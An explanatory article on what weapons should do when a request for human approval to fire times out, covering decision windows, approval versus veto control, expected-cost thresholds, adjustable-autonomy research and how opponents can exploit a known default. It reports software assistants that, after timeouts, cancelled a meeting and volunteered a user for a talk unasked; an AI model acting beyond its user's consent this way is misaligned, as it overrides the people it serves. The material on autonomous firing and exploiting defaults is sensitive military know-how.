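# Default actions when a request for human approval times out in time-critical weapon engagements

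## The problem of an unanswered request to fire

Many weapons need a person's permission to fire. An air defence battery, a counter-drone gun or an armed drone detects a target, classifies it, proposes an attack and waits for an operator to agree. If the target is fast or about to disappear, the chance to fire can pass before anyone answers. An engineer or commander has chosen in advance whether the weapon fires if no answer comes in time. People who build, command and regulate these weapons disagree over what that choice should be, and over whether a human has decided anything when a weapon fires because nobody replied.

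In late 2023 the crew of the American destroyer Carney began shooting down missiles and drones that Houthi forces in Yemen fired at ships in the Red Sea. Navy Times, in *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, quoted the ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, on how long the crew had to respond to an anti-ship ballistic missile: "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the crew had to detect the missile, judge whether it was inbound and choose how to engage it in that time. CBS News likewise reported that crews on the American warships there often had only seconds to decide. The Carney's crew made these decisions aboard the ship, and a call to a headquarters ashore could have taken the full nine seconds.

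A *referral* is a request from a weapon system or its crew to a human with authority to decide whether to engage. The *decision window* is the time between a usable identification of the target and the last moment when firing can still work. A *timeout* occurs when that window, or a set waiting time, ends without a human answer. The *default action* is what the system does then. Both firing and holding fire can go wrong. A *leaker* is a hostile missile or drone that gets through because nobody engaged it or because the shot missed. A *wrongful engagement* is firing on a friendly, civilian or otherwise unlawful target.

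### How long a human has

In a hypothetical engagement, a radar detects a drone 3 km away, flying straight at a base at 50 m/s. The defenders want to hit it 500 m from the base with an interceptor that flies at 100 m/s. The drone takes 50 s to cover the 2,500 m to that point. The interceptor needs 5 s to fly 500 m, so it must launch by second 45. Tracking and classification take the first 15 s, leaving a human 30 s to notice the request, understand it, decide and respond.

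In general, write R for the detection range, K for the distance at which the interceptor must hit, v for the drone's speed, u for the interceptor's speed and c for the time that classification takes. The decision window W is then

W = (R − K)/v − K/u − c

With everything except the drone's speed held fixed, the illustrative figures come out as follows.

| Drone speed | Drone reaches the 500 m line | Latest launch | Time left for a human |
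|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 50 s | 45 s | 30 s |
| 100 m/s | 25 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| 125 m/s | 20 s | 15 s | 0 s |
| 150 m/s | about 17 s | about 12 s | none |

Doubling the drone's speed from 50 to 100 m/s cuts the human's decision window by five sixths, because the interceptor's flight and the classification take as long as before. At 150 m/s the launch deadline passes about three seconds before classification ends, so the system has nothing reliable to refer to a human until it is too late to act. A commander who wants such a drone shot down must give the instruction beforehand, and that instruction can be based only on what the radar measures in the first 12 s, such as speed and heading.

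One more kilometre of detection range adds 20 s of decision time against the slow drone but less than 7 s against the fast one. Doubling the interceptor's speed adds only 2.5 s against either. The defenders can also take a *delaying action*, a step that gives them more time to decide or keeps an option open, such as manoeuvring, jamming, or launching an interceptor that the operator can still abort. In the example, an abortable interceptor would let a human call off the attack until almost second 50. It would still need a default, because an interceptor already in the air must either continue or break off if the operator doesn't respond.

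Published figures suggest that the slow drone is a realistic case, but missiles leave much less time for a decision. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) collected open-source speeds for eight missiles and drones and ranges for American radars. Their figure for Iran's Shahed-129 drone is 2.92 km a minute, or about 49 m/s. Their figure for the Russian P-270 Moskit missile works out at roughly a kilometre a second, so a radar with a range of 10 km gives less than ten seconds' warning, and classification and the interceptor's flight use up some of that. The team dropped the two Army radars with ranges of 10 and 20 km from their analysis because they left well under a minute, although the same radars would give several minutes against the Shahed-129. Even the Navy's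 Aegis radar, with a range of 310 km, allowed only 1.5 minutes against a hypersonic missile. The team split that time evenly over 17 steps, from first detection to the decision on a second shot, leaving about five seconds a step.

### Approval control and veto control

Engineers had a vocabulary for dividing such steps between people and machines long before counter-drone defence. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which was about remote-controlled vehicles for underwater search and recovery. The levels run from 1, where the operator does everything, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the operator. Sheridan later explained in his textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they proposed the levels because people at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or not.

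The middle levels of the scale matter most for an unanswered request. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer on air defence for the US Army Research Laboratory, includes a version of the scale adapted from Sheridan (1992). At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At level 6, it gives the operator "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7, it acts and then informs the operator.

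Under *approval control* (level 5), the weapon fires only if a human says yes. Under *veto control* (level 6), it fires unless a human says no in time. Aviation researchers call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception, respectively. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the human as "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for human input, and "on the loop" when the machine works by itself while a human watches and can intervene.

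Both designs have a default even if no one specifies what happens at a timeout. If the operator does not answer, the weapon holds fire under approval control (level 5) but fires under veto control (level 6). Moving from level 5 to level 6 therefore reverses the outcome of an unanswered request, although it looks like a modest increase in automation because the levels are adjacent on the scale.

The length of the decision window matters as much as the level on the scale. With 30 s to spare, an operator under either design can examine the track and decide. In the 150 m/s case, there is no time to do this, so a weapon under approval control in effect never fires at such targets. Under veto control, the weapon effectively operates at level 7 because the veto expires before anyone can use it. The scale does not specify how short the "restricted time" may be.

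In his textbook, Sheridan answers critics who wanted design guidance from the levels by pointing out that the original report was never meant to provide it. Ben Shneiderman made a broader objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He called the scale "mind-limiting" because it has a single dimension, on which more automation must mean less human control, and he proposed measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. Scharre and Horowitz preferred to ask which task a machine performs by itself. The scale is still useful for unanswered requests as long as one applies it only to the act of firing and states the time alongside the level.

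Jones and colleagues encountered this problem when they gave each of their 17 steps its own level, based on how likely an error was and how much harm it would do. They assigned level 10 to collecting sensor data and level 5 to both attacking the target and authorizing a second attack. They then checked the total time against a scenario that allowed 9.72 minutes, found it too slow, and concluded that defenders would probably have to tolerate more risk. This is weaker evidence against approval control than it looks, because the team did not time any operators. They divided a slow scenario of 58.7 minutes by 17 and assigned the result, about three and a half minutes, to every fully manual step. The total would be considerably different if an operator needed only ten seconds to approve a shot. The analysis still supports the more modest conclusion that delays add up quickly when humans are involved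 at several steps in a row.

People who work with automation tend to want to approve its actions, except when time is short. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, and the pilots most often gave control as their reason. They moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. A missile attack brings time pressure and a high workload, but the task is critical, so the survey does not show which approach the same pilots would prefer with a weapon. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany, takes a similar position on defence against hypersonic missiles. It favours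 consent because consent keeps the operator engaged, but makes an exception when the available time is close to zero, which covers most of the cases in which a timeout is likely.

### Hold, engage, or follow a rule

Under approval control, the default is *hold*. It cannot cause a wrongful engagement, and its only failures are leakers (incoming threats that get past the defense) and escaped targets. The default under veto control is *engage*, so the system will sometimes fire on a target that an attentive operator would have spared.

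A *pre-authorized rule* is an instruction, set by a commander before the engagement, that states which targets the weapon may engage, where and when, without a further order. A commander might allow a battery to fire between dusk and dawn on any object that approaches the base from the north faster than 200 m/s, and require it to hold fire on everything else. If a request for approval times out, the system checks the target against the rule and fires only if the rule covers it. Always holding is the limiting case in which the rule covers no targets, and always engaging is the one in which it covers all of them. Air defence units already use a similar but coarser instruction, the *weapons control status*, which is a standing order (free, tight or hold) that sets which targets they may engage without asking again.

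A system should refer a target to the operator even when a rule already covers it, because the operator may know something that the commander who set the rule did not. If there is time, the operator can stop a launch that the rule would allow, or approve one that it would not. If time runs out, the last human judgement that applies is the commander's, and the commander judged a kind of target, perhaps hours earlier, without having seen this one.

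Hawley and colleagues drew on Sheridan's distinction between shared and traded control. In shared control, the human and the computer handle different parts of a job at the same time. In traded control, one hands the job over to the other, and the difficulty is deciding when to hand it over and when the human should take it back. Their example is an operator of Patriot, the American air defence missile system, who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to meet a ballistic missile. That operator hands over control on purpose, knowing the situation, whereas a system that engages by default takes control when a timer runs out, whether or not anyone is aware of the handover.

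### What silence can mean

A request to fire can go unanswered for several reasons. One is that the operator did not see it. Cowen and Williams list long stable periods with few critical decisions, monotony, fatigue and boredom as factors that dull the attention of people who supervise automation. An air defence crew can spend weeks in those conditions before the first real attack.

An operator who has seen a request may not answer it because they are busy with something else or cannot decide. Attacks tend to bring many targets at once, so requests pile up when operators have the least attention to give. In an older Army technical report, *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, Chinnis and colleagues found that under low loads, where people had information missing from the computer's model, any arrangement that included a human beat the automated system alone. Under high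 loads, the full benefit of human participation remained only if the computer directed people's attention to the problems where it needed their help. The study tested task allocation, not timeouts, but its findings suggest that an overloaded crew's silence is weak evidence of what they think of a given target.

The link may also have failed. Jamming, damage or terrain can block the request, so that the operator never learns of it, or block the answer, so that the operator believes the matter is settled. Finally, the operator may have looked at the track, disliked what they saw, and withheld consent by not answering.

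In all of these cases, the weapon receives no valid message before the deadline, so the missing reply alone does not show which one has occurred. Engineers can add signals that help distinguish some of them. A key for acknowledging the request shows that someone noticed it, but not that they have reached a decision. A test signal every second shows that the link was working a second ago. If a signal fails to arrive, the system has to wait for a few more before it can tell a dead link from a late message, which uses up part of the decision window. There is time for this when 30 s remain, but not when only 5 s remain.

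Even when operators have a separate button for "no", whether they press it depends on the default. Under approval control, an operator who objects can do nothing, because the weapon will not fire without approval. Silence is therefore weak evidence of refusal. Under veto control, operators who agree have no need to act, so silence is weak evidence of assent. The silence each design produces thus gives some support to its own default. Under both designs, however, silence can also result from an unseen request, an overloaded operator or a broken link, none of which indicates a judgement about the target.

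An operator who loses track of the mode may also allow an attack they meant to refuse. If they think the system is under approval control when it is under veto control, they may withhold consent to stop the attack, but the system will proceed because they have not vetoed it. It is hard to say how often weapon crews make this mistake. In the survey of airline pilots, 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at some point, but that figure covers surprises of every kind.

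### What is at stake when nobody answers

How much an unanswered request matters depends on the target. The case for firing without an answer is easiest to make against an *inbound munition*, meaning a rocket, shell or missile already heading for people or ships. It carries no one, and holding fire may kill the people in its path. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences that have a human-supervised autonomous mode, for attacks on bases and vehicles that leave too little time for a human to respond. A needless launch mostly wastes an interceptor, which can be expensive (CBS News put the Navy's Standard missiles at up to $4 million each) but kills no one as long as the object is a munition and the interceptor comes down somewhere harmless.

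*Aircraft that may have a crew, and drones*, are harder cases. An aircraft on the radar may be an enemy bomber, a returning friendly fighter or an airliner, and a drone may belong to one's own side. Holding fire can still lead to deaths, but so can firing. A system may also mistake an aircraft for a missile. Hawley and colleagues credited Patriot's automatic mode with successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, but also reported an "unacceptable number of fratricidal engagements", which they attributed to misclassified tracks. An order to fire automatically only at missiles protects aircrews only if the system can tell a missile from an aircraft, and a short timeline leaves less time to do so.

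The balance shifts again with *fleeting ground targets*, such as a mobile launcher leaving its shelter or a vehicle crossing open ground between two buildings, which can be struck for only a minute or two. If the weapon holds fire, the attacker usually loses an opportunity, but nobody on the attacker's side dies from the delay unless the launcher is about to fire, which is closer to missile defence. The timeout is also a guess or an arbitrary number, because nobody knows when a vehicle will turn into a garage, whereas a defender can compute the last useful moment from range and speed, as in the drone example. The identification grows stale while the request sits unanswered, because people can walk into the area. A default of engage would therefore mean firing on older information than the operator first had, often with no immediate threat to life to justify the hurry.

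## Choosing a default by expected cost

One way to choose between holding fire and engaging is to put a price on each mistake and see which default costs less on average. Suppose a request has timed out and the target is hostile with probability p. Let L be the loss from a leaker and F the loss from a wrongful engagement, in the same unit. Holding fire costs L if the target is hostile and nothing if it isn't, so its expected cost is pL. Engaging costs F if the target is not hostile, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Engaging is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pL, which rearranges to

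p > F/(F + L)

The threshold for engaging depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a wrongful engagement is four times as bad as letting a hostile target through, say F = 20 and L = 5, the weapon should engage at a timeout only if the target is more than 80% likely to be hostile. Invented losses can illustrate how much the threshold varies between kinds of target.

| Target | L | F | Engage if p exceeds |
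|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket falling towards a base in open desert | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Aircraft that may have a crew | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Vehicle crossing open ground | 1 | 20 | 95% |

A battery would fire at almost anything that looked like a rocket if its threshold were 2%, but it would rarely fire at a vehicle that nobody had checked if its threshold were 95%.

The rule assumes that a shot always destroys its target and costs nothing. An unreliable weapon doesn't necessarily change the answer. If every shot has a 70% chance of destroying whatever it is aimed at, then firing prevents only 70% of the leakers but also kills only 70% of the friendly aircraft, and the threshold stays at 80%. It moves when the two chances differ, as they might between a missile that manoeuvres and an airliner on a straight course. Let a be the chance that a shot destroys a hostile target, b the chance that it destroys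 a non-hostile one, and m the cost of the interceptor. The weapon should then engage if

p > (m + bF)/(aL + bF)

With a = 0.5, b = 1 and a free interceptor, the threshold rises from 80% to 89%. If the interceptor costs 1 unit, the threshold rises to 93%. If m is larger than aL, the threshold exceeds 100%, so firing is not worthwhile even if the target is certainly hostile. This might be the case for a cheap drone heading for an empty field.

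A second line of defence also raises the threshold. If a gun near the base would stop 60% of the missiles that an outer battery lets through, the outer battery's loss from holding fire falls from 5 to 2, and its threshold rises to 91%. The gun has nothing behind it, so its threshold stays at 80%. The same track could therefore justify holding fire by default at the outer battery and engaging by default at the gun.

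### The cases that time out

The probability p is harder to estimate than it looks. Suppose a battery refers 100 targets to its operators, 90 of them hostile, and the decision window is 11 s. The operators' response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 s, so an operator who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next second as in any earlier one. These times are invented, though researchers have measured real ones in the laboratory. The share of requests still unanswered after 11 s is e^(−11/12), so about 40 of the 100 time out. For simplicity, assume the 60 answers are all correct and have zero cost.

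If hostile and non-hostile targets are equally likely to time out, 36 of the 40 are hostile. With L = 5 and F = 20, the expected cost is 36 × 5 = 180 for a default of hold and 4 × 20 = 80 for a default of engage, so engaging has the lower expected cost.

But operators probably take longer over ambiguous tracks, and ambiguous tracks are more likely to be friendly or civilian. Suppose that 8 of the 10 non-hostile targets time out, along with 32 of the 90 hostile ones. The expected cost of holding is now 32 × 5 = 160, and that of engaging is 8 × 20 = 160. Engaging no longer has an advantage, although the mix of targets, the number of timeouts and the cost assigned to each error are unchanged. If only 30 of the 40 targets that timed out were hostile, holding would have the lower expected cost, at 150 against 200.

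A default should be judged only on requests that time out, because those are the only ones it applies to. Testing it on all 100 referrals is misleading, because an engineer will see that 90% of the targets were hostile and conclude that engaging is safe. Testing it on the answered requests is even more misleading. In the tied case, 58 of the 60 targets in answered requests were hostile, or 97%, because the operators dealt with the easy requests and let the hard ones time out.

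The bias can also run the other way. If requests time out mainly because a mass attack has overwhelmed the crew, the timeouts will cluster in the minutes when nearly everything on the radar is hostile. If 39 of the 40 were hostile, holding would cost 195 and engaging would cost 20. The engineer therefore needs to know why requests go unanswered as well as how often.

A pre-authorized rule can have a lower expected cost than either default if the radar can measure something that helps distinguish hostile targets from the rest. Suppose that in the tied case 20 of the 40 targets are fast and heading straight for the base, and 19 of these are hostile. Of the other 20, 13 are hostile. A rule that allows engagement of only the fast, inbound targets results in one wrongful engagement (20) and 13 leakers (65), for a total of 85, just over half the cost of holding or engaging throughout. The rule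 works because the share of hostile targets is above the threshold in the first group (95%) and below it in the second (65%). If speed and heading were unrelated to whether a target was hostile, both groups would be 80% hostile and the rule would cost the same as either default.

### Authority near the deadline

Human factors researchers have used the same arithmetic to choose whether a person or a machine should make a decision. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, worked out a criterion for assigning fault-detection tasks to whichever has the better expected value. The calculation uses the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm for the human and for the machine, the prior probability of a fault, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

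In those terms, a default is a crude detector. Holding fire misses every hostile target whose request times out but never produces a false alarm, while engaging misses none but fires on every target that isn't hostile. The rule for fast, inbound targets misses 13 of 32 hostile targets and fires wrongly on one of 8 others. The criterion is weak for this purpose because none of its inputs is a time. An operator who judges every track correctly but takes 15 s for each would score perfectly, even though they would never answer within an 11 s window.

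Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, added the time limit. His example is an engine failure during takeoff, which he analysed in papers from 1997 to 2000 and summarised in *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003). Below a speed called V1, the pilot should abort, and above it the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. Pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and start to slow the aircraft. In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may hesitate or misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. He gives a wrong or late decision a cost that depends on the circumstances.

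Inagaki compared expected losses and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot may hesitate over whether the alert is real. In between, who should decide depends on the situation. He also found that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which pilots have to interpret. In later experiments with Takae and Moray, however, improving the display alone led to less accuracy than having people and automation trade authority.

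This is a fairly strong argument against always insisting on a human answer, since waiting for one can cause more deaths than it prevents. It applies only partly to weapons. Inagaki could compare the losses from wrongly aborting and wrongly continuing without much controversy because both errors endanger the same people on the aircraft, whereas a weapon crew has to compare its own deaths with those of strangers.

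Inagaki's other aviation example is a system on some combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is imminent. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the aircraft clear. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, or veto control, and few people would object to it. A needless pull-up wastes some height and speed, whereas a missed one kills the pilot, so the threshold for acting is close to zero. In the example above, the same design for a missile aimed at an unidentified aircraft has a threshold of 80%. Whether engaging by default is reasonable therefore depends heavily on what happens when it is wrong.

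The main attraction of veto control is speed. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a simulation of the emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube at a nuclear power plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the tasks, although level 7 put less mental load on the operator. These results favour veto over approval when finishing quickly is the aim, but completion time doesn't account for errors, and closing the wrong valve is a different kind of error from shooting down the wrong aircraft. People may also resist giving up authority. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, thought that automation that takes over decisions when time is short was necessary and effective, but that it was not obvious humans would accept it.

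### A five-minute timeout in an office

The most detailed theory of how to handle an unanswered request comes from a system for arranging meetings. From June 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found people to give talks. Each user had an assistant called Friday, whose hardest task was to determine whether its user would get to a meeting on time. Asking the user usually gave a better answer than the software could produce alone, but the user might not reply while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

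*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday went wrong. The software learned from past choices what its user tended to prefer and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a response, which wasted the time of the other people at the meeting. The developers then added a fixed limit, so that Friday acted by itself if the user did not respond within five minutes.

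Performance improved, but the system made some bad mistakes when it ran around the clock. After one timeout, Pynadath's assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another, Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Two other failures had less to do with the timer. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Another assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not include the nuisance to everyone else.

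The researchers concluded from the cancelled meeting with the director that the software should weigh the possible harm before making a risky decision. For the research meeting and the presentation, they thought it should have taken the less harmful step of delaying, to give the user more time to respond. A timeout by itself neither weighs harm nor gives the user more time. It determines when the machine takes over, without assessing whether the machine is fit to decide.

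### Ask, wait, then act

Scerri and his co-authors replaced the fixed timeout with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that pass a decision between people and software or change the deadline. They wrote H for giving the decision to the human and A for giving it to the software agent. H(T)A means that the human is asked first, and the agent decides if the human hasn't answered within time T. In H(5)A, the wait is up to five minutes.

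The weapon designs fit this notation. Approval control is H alone, because the system asks and waits, and once the decision window has closed, waiting amounts to holding fire. Veto control is H(T)A, where A means fire. A pre-authorized rule is also H(T)A, but A means checking the target against the commander's instruction.

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of each. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of H(T)A is

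EU = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) [q_H(t) − w(t)] dt + S(T) [q_A(T) − w(T)]

The first part of the formula is the human's contribution. Here r(t) is the probability density of the human's response time, and the integral from 0 to T covers every moment at which the human might answer before the timeout. The quality of the human's decision at time t is q_H(t), which combines the chance of each outcome with its value, and w(t) is the harm already done by leaving the decision open until t. The second part is the default's contribution, where S(T) is the probability that the human hasn't answered by T, q_A(T) is the quality of the software's decision at that moment, and w(T) is the harm done by waiting until then.

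In the earlier example, a correct decision has utility 0 and a loss has negative utility. Because the human's answers are correct (q_H = 0) and waiting causes no loss until second 11, the integral is zero. If 36 of the 40 timed-out targets are hostile and the default is engage, the average loss at a timeout is 2, so q_A = −2. With S(11) = 0.4, the expected utility is −0.8 per referral, or −80 over 100 referrals. With a default of hold, q_A is −4.5 and the total is −180.

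The equation also indicates how long to wait. Waiting another second pays off as long as

(chance of an answer in that second) × (q_H − q_A) > (extra waiting cost in that second)

where the chance is for a human who has not yet answered. If waiting is free until the last possible launch, and the human decides better than the default, the system should wait until the last possible launch. Often it isn't free. A late launch may leave no time for a second shot or give the interceptor a worse angle. In the example, the chance of an answer is 1 in 12 each second and the gap between human and default is 2, so another second of waiting is worth about 0.17. If 90% of the targets are hostile and a leaker costs 5, that gain disappears once each second of delay lowers the chance of destroying a hostile target by about four percentage points. A system with a steeper decline should stop waiting earlier,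 even though it could still fire later.

Scerri and colleagues also proved that the software should take a decision back if, at some point before the deadline, the expected cost of continuing to wait is greater than the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own. If waiting costs build up steadily and the human is equally likely to respond at any moment, the software may do best to leave the decision with the human indefinitely. Missile defence is very different, because the cost of waiting is small for several seconds and then jumps to the full loss from a missile getting through. Even so, holding fire is the better default if the machine's judgement of the target is poor enough that the difference in quality outweighs this jump.

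The model explains the failure of the five-minute limit fairly well. H(5)A scored highly when the user and the software made decisions of similar quality, and very badly when the user's decisions were ten times as good. Users took an average of five minutes to respond at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device, while decisions about giving a presentation took about two days. If response times are exponentially distributed, as the model assumes, a five-minute limit would expire on 37% of requests to someone at a desk and 92% of requests to someone carrying a handheld. It would expire nearly every time for presentations, so the developers had in effect given those decisions to the software, even though it still asked the users.

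A weapon with one waiting time for all its operators could have the same problem. A limit that suits a rested operator watching one track may give a crew handling twelve almost no chance to answer. Lengthening the limit doesn't help once the target's speed has fixed the decision window, so the designer has to improve the default or find more time.

### Buying time

The strategies include a step, written D, that changes the deadline. In Electric Elves, D usually meant postponing the meeting. The model gives each D a value, which is the time gained, and a cost, which applies immediately. After a 15-minute postponement, waiting costs build up as if it were 15 minutes earlier. The strategy HDA means asking the human, postponing if there is no answer, and acting if there is still no answer.

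D corresponds to a delaying action in a weapon engagement. Suppose that in the tied example the defenders can gain another 10 s at second 11 by manoeuvring or jamming. An operator who hasn't answered by then has a 57% chance of answering in the extra time. Each timeout in that example has an expected cost of 4, whichever default applies, so a delaying action is worth about 2.3 units for each request that would otherwise have timed out, almost half the loss from a leaker. The expected cost of a manoeuvre may well be higher than 2.3 if it exposes the ship to a second missile, whereas that of a few seconds of jamming may be very low.

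Launching an interceptor that the operator can still abort uses no extra interceptors if the operator then approves the attack, because the defenders would have launched it anyway. If the operator aborts, the defenders lose an interceptor. This default is most attractive when most targets are hostile and operators often need a few more seconds to be sure.

Scerri and colleagues found that a delay is most valuable when people respond at intermediate speeds. The example shows the same pattern. With a mean response time of 12 s, an extra 10 s would rescue about 23 of every 100 requests. With a mean of 2 s, it would rescue fewer than one, because nearly everyone has already answered within 11 s. With a mean of two minutes, it would rescue about 7, because most operators will not answer in the extra time either. Delaying actions therefore help a crew that is slightly too slow, but do little if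 the crew has lost its radio link.

No single number of delays is best for every problem. For any number of delays, some combination of response times, waiting costs and decision quality provably makes it optimal. In practice, each delay tends to be worth less, or to cost more, than the one before. Postponing a meeting a third time annoys the attendees more than postponing it once. A ship can turn away once, but by the third turn it may be out of position or the missile may have arrived.

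### What replaced the timeout

The improved version of Electric Elves chose its steps with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the states a system can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of what happens next and the reward or penalty. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every state, taking into account what is likely to follow. For a single meeting, the model had 2,800 states, defined by details such as the user's location, any response, the time relative to the meeting and the meeting's status.

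The software could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various lengths of time, cancel it or announce whether the user would attend. For one class of meetings, the policy was to ask first, wait if the user left without answering, and postpone by 15 minutes if the user still hadn't turned up. The developers gave a fourth postponement an infinite cost, so the software could never again delay a meeting almost 50 times.

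Users could also forbid or require an action in a particular situation, and the algorithm considered only plans that satisfied these constraints. Some users banned the software from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some banned it from acting alone in certain situations. For example, a user who always answers when in the office could forbid the software to act alone when the user was there at the time of a meeting. A constraint also ruled out earlier steps that could lead to a forbidden situation, so the software could not reach a point where every remaining option broke a rule.

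This feature is perhaps the most useful one for weapons. A constraint that forbids firing on a protected type of aircraft without human approval holds whatever the value of L, whereas an expected-cost calculation will recommend firing if someone enters a high enough L. The commander has to accept that the constraint will sometimes let an attacker through.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the software made at least half of the delays by itself. It also chose the presenter in five of seven auctions for research talks, leaving two unusual cases to a human. Scerri and colleagues reported that it "consistently made sensible [adjustable autonomy] decisions".

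That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about weapons. The developers were among the users and judged the decisions themselves. They assumed that any answer from a user was correct, which is reasonable for someone's own diary but not for an unidentified aircraft. They could also learn how people respond from hundreds of ordinary meetings, and a wrongly cancelled meeting can be put back in the calendar. Their results support planning in advance for an unanswered request, but don't show that anyone could estimate the numbers needed for a missile attack.

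Later work moved closer to military problems. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied the strategies to a large number of drones and a small number of humans, aiming to use human judgement without letting slow answers disrupt the group. In *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2009) addressed two weaknesses that matter more when time is short. Earlier planners divided time into steps. Long steps make the timing of a handover inaccurate and short ones make the calculation slow, so the 2009 paper treated time as continuous and let the system interrupt an action at any point. It also let the system spend some of the remaining time trying to resolve a conflict between the human's answer and the software's own assessment, instead of accepting the answer straight away. The method was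 tested in a simulated disaster response.

Planning in continuous time is clearly better for an 11 s window, since a planner that works in 5 s steps has only two chances to change its plan. Planning for disagreement is less certain to help. An operator who says "no" to what the machine classifies as a missile may have noticed something important or may have looked at the wrong track, and finding out which uses up part of the same window.

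### Disputed prices and shared errors

All of these methods need values for L and F, and people will disagree about them. The captain of a ship under attack and a minister responsible for airline safety can reasonably want different thresholds for the same track. L also varies by target, because a missile heading for a barracks is worse than one heading for an empty hangar.

Agreeing on a ratio between the two harms may be easier than agreeing on a value for each. If 36 of the 40 timed-out targets are hostile, there are nine hostile targets for every non-hostile one, so engaging is the better default unless a wrongful engagement is more than nine times as bad as a leaker. If 32 are hostile, the break-even ratio is four. A commander can then say how many leakers they would accept to avoid shooting down one friendly aircraft. If someone refuses to make that trade at any ratio, the designer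 should build the refusal in as a constraint.

The estimate of p is also imprecise. With 40 timeouts and a true hostile share of 90%, the count of hostile targets would usually fall between 32 and 40 by chance alone. A count of 32 would put the estimate at 80%, where the two defaults have the same expected cost. At the true share of 90%, engaging has less than half the expected cost of holding. Forty real timeouts would therefore barely distinguish a tie from a clear advantage for engaging, and few forces have nearly that many on record. Exercises can supply more cases, but those cases are only as realistic as the targets used.

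Adding up average costs also hides the risk that the same error will occur in many weapons at once. Suppose 50 batteries each detect one returning friendly aircraft. If each operator has an independent 2% chance of misjudging it, the expected number of wrongful engagements is one, and the chance of five or more is about 0.3%. Now suppose all 50 batteries have the same default, and there is a 2% chance that its software misclassifies this type of aircraft. The expected number is still one, but there is now a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of 50.

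With F = 20, the expected cost is 20 either way. A commander would be right to fear the shared error more. Losing 50 aircraft in an afternoon could end an air campaign or an alliance, which is worse than 50 separate losses spread over years. Someone might notice after the first loss and switch the other batteries to hold, but the default exists because humans have only seconds, so there may not be time for that. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. A commander who wanted to limit the worst outcome of a single timeout would always hold in this example, because the worst outcome is 20 for firing and 5 for holding, whatever the value of p.

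### An opponent who knows the default

So far p has been a fact about the world, like the weather. In a war, the other side can change it.

If an opponent knows that a battery holds fire at a timeout, the obvious tactic is to cause timeouts, which doesn't require a better missile. A swarm of decoys that triples the operators' mean response time from 12 to 36 s would raise the number of timeouts among the 100 referrals from 40 to about 74. If 90% of the referrals that time out are for hostile targets, this raises the expected cost of holding fire from 180 to about 330. Jamming the link completely makes all 100 time out and raises the expected cost to 450.

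In these conditions, with the link jammed, a default of engage looks much better, at a cost of 200. But an opponent who knows about that default can instead try to provoke a wrongful engagement. They might send a missile along an airliner's route, or jam the link when the defender's own aircraft are returning home. They can also send cheap decoys to use up expensive interceptors. Each friendly aircraft that the battery shoots down costs the defender 20, four times as much as a leaker.

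In a simple game model, an opponent chooses whether each timed-out track is a real missile or a provocation involving a friendly or civilian aircraft, and tries to do as much damage as possible. If the opponent knows the default is to hold, they send only missiles, at a cost to the defender of 5 per timeout; if they know it is to engage, they arrange only provocations, at a cost of 20. The defender does best by engaging at random one time in five, which lowers the expected cost to 4. The opponent's best mix is 80% missiles and 20% provocations, the same mix at which the two defaults tie in the worked example. A capable opponent would therefore push timed-out cases towards the point where neither default is better than the other.

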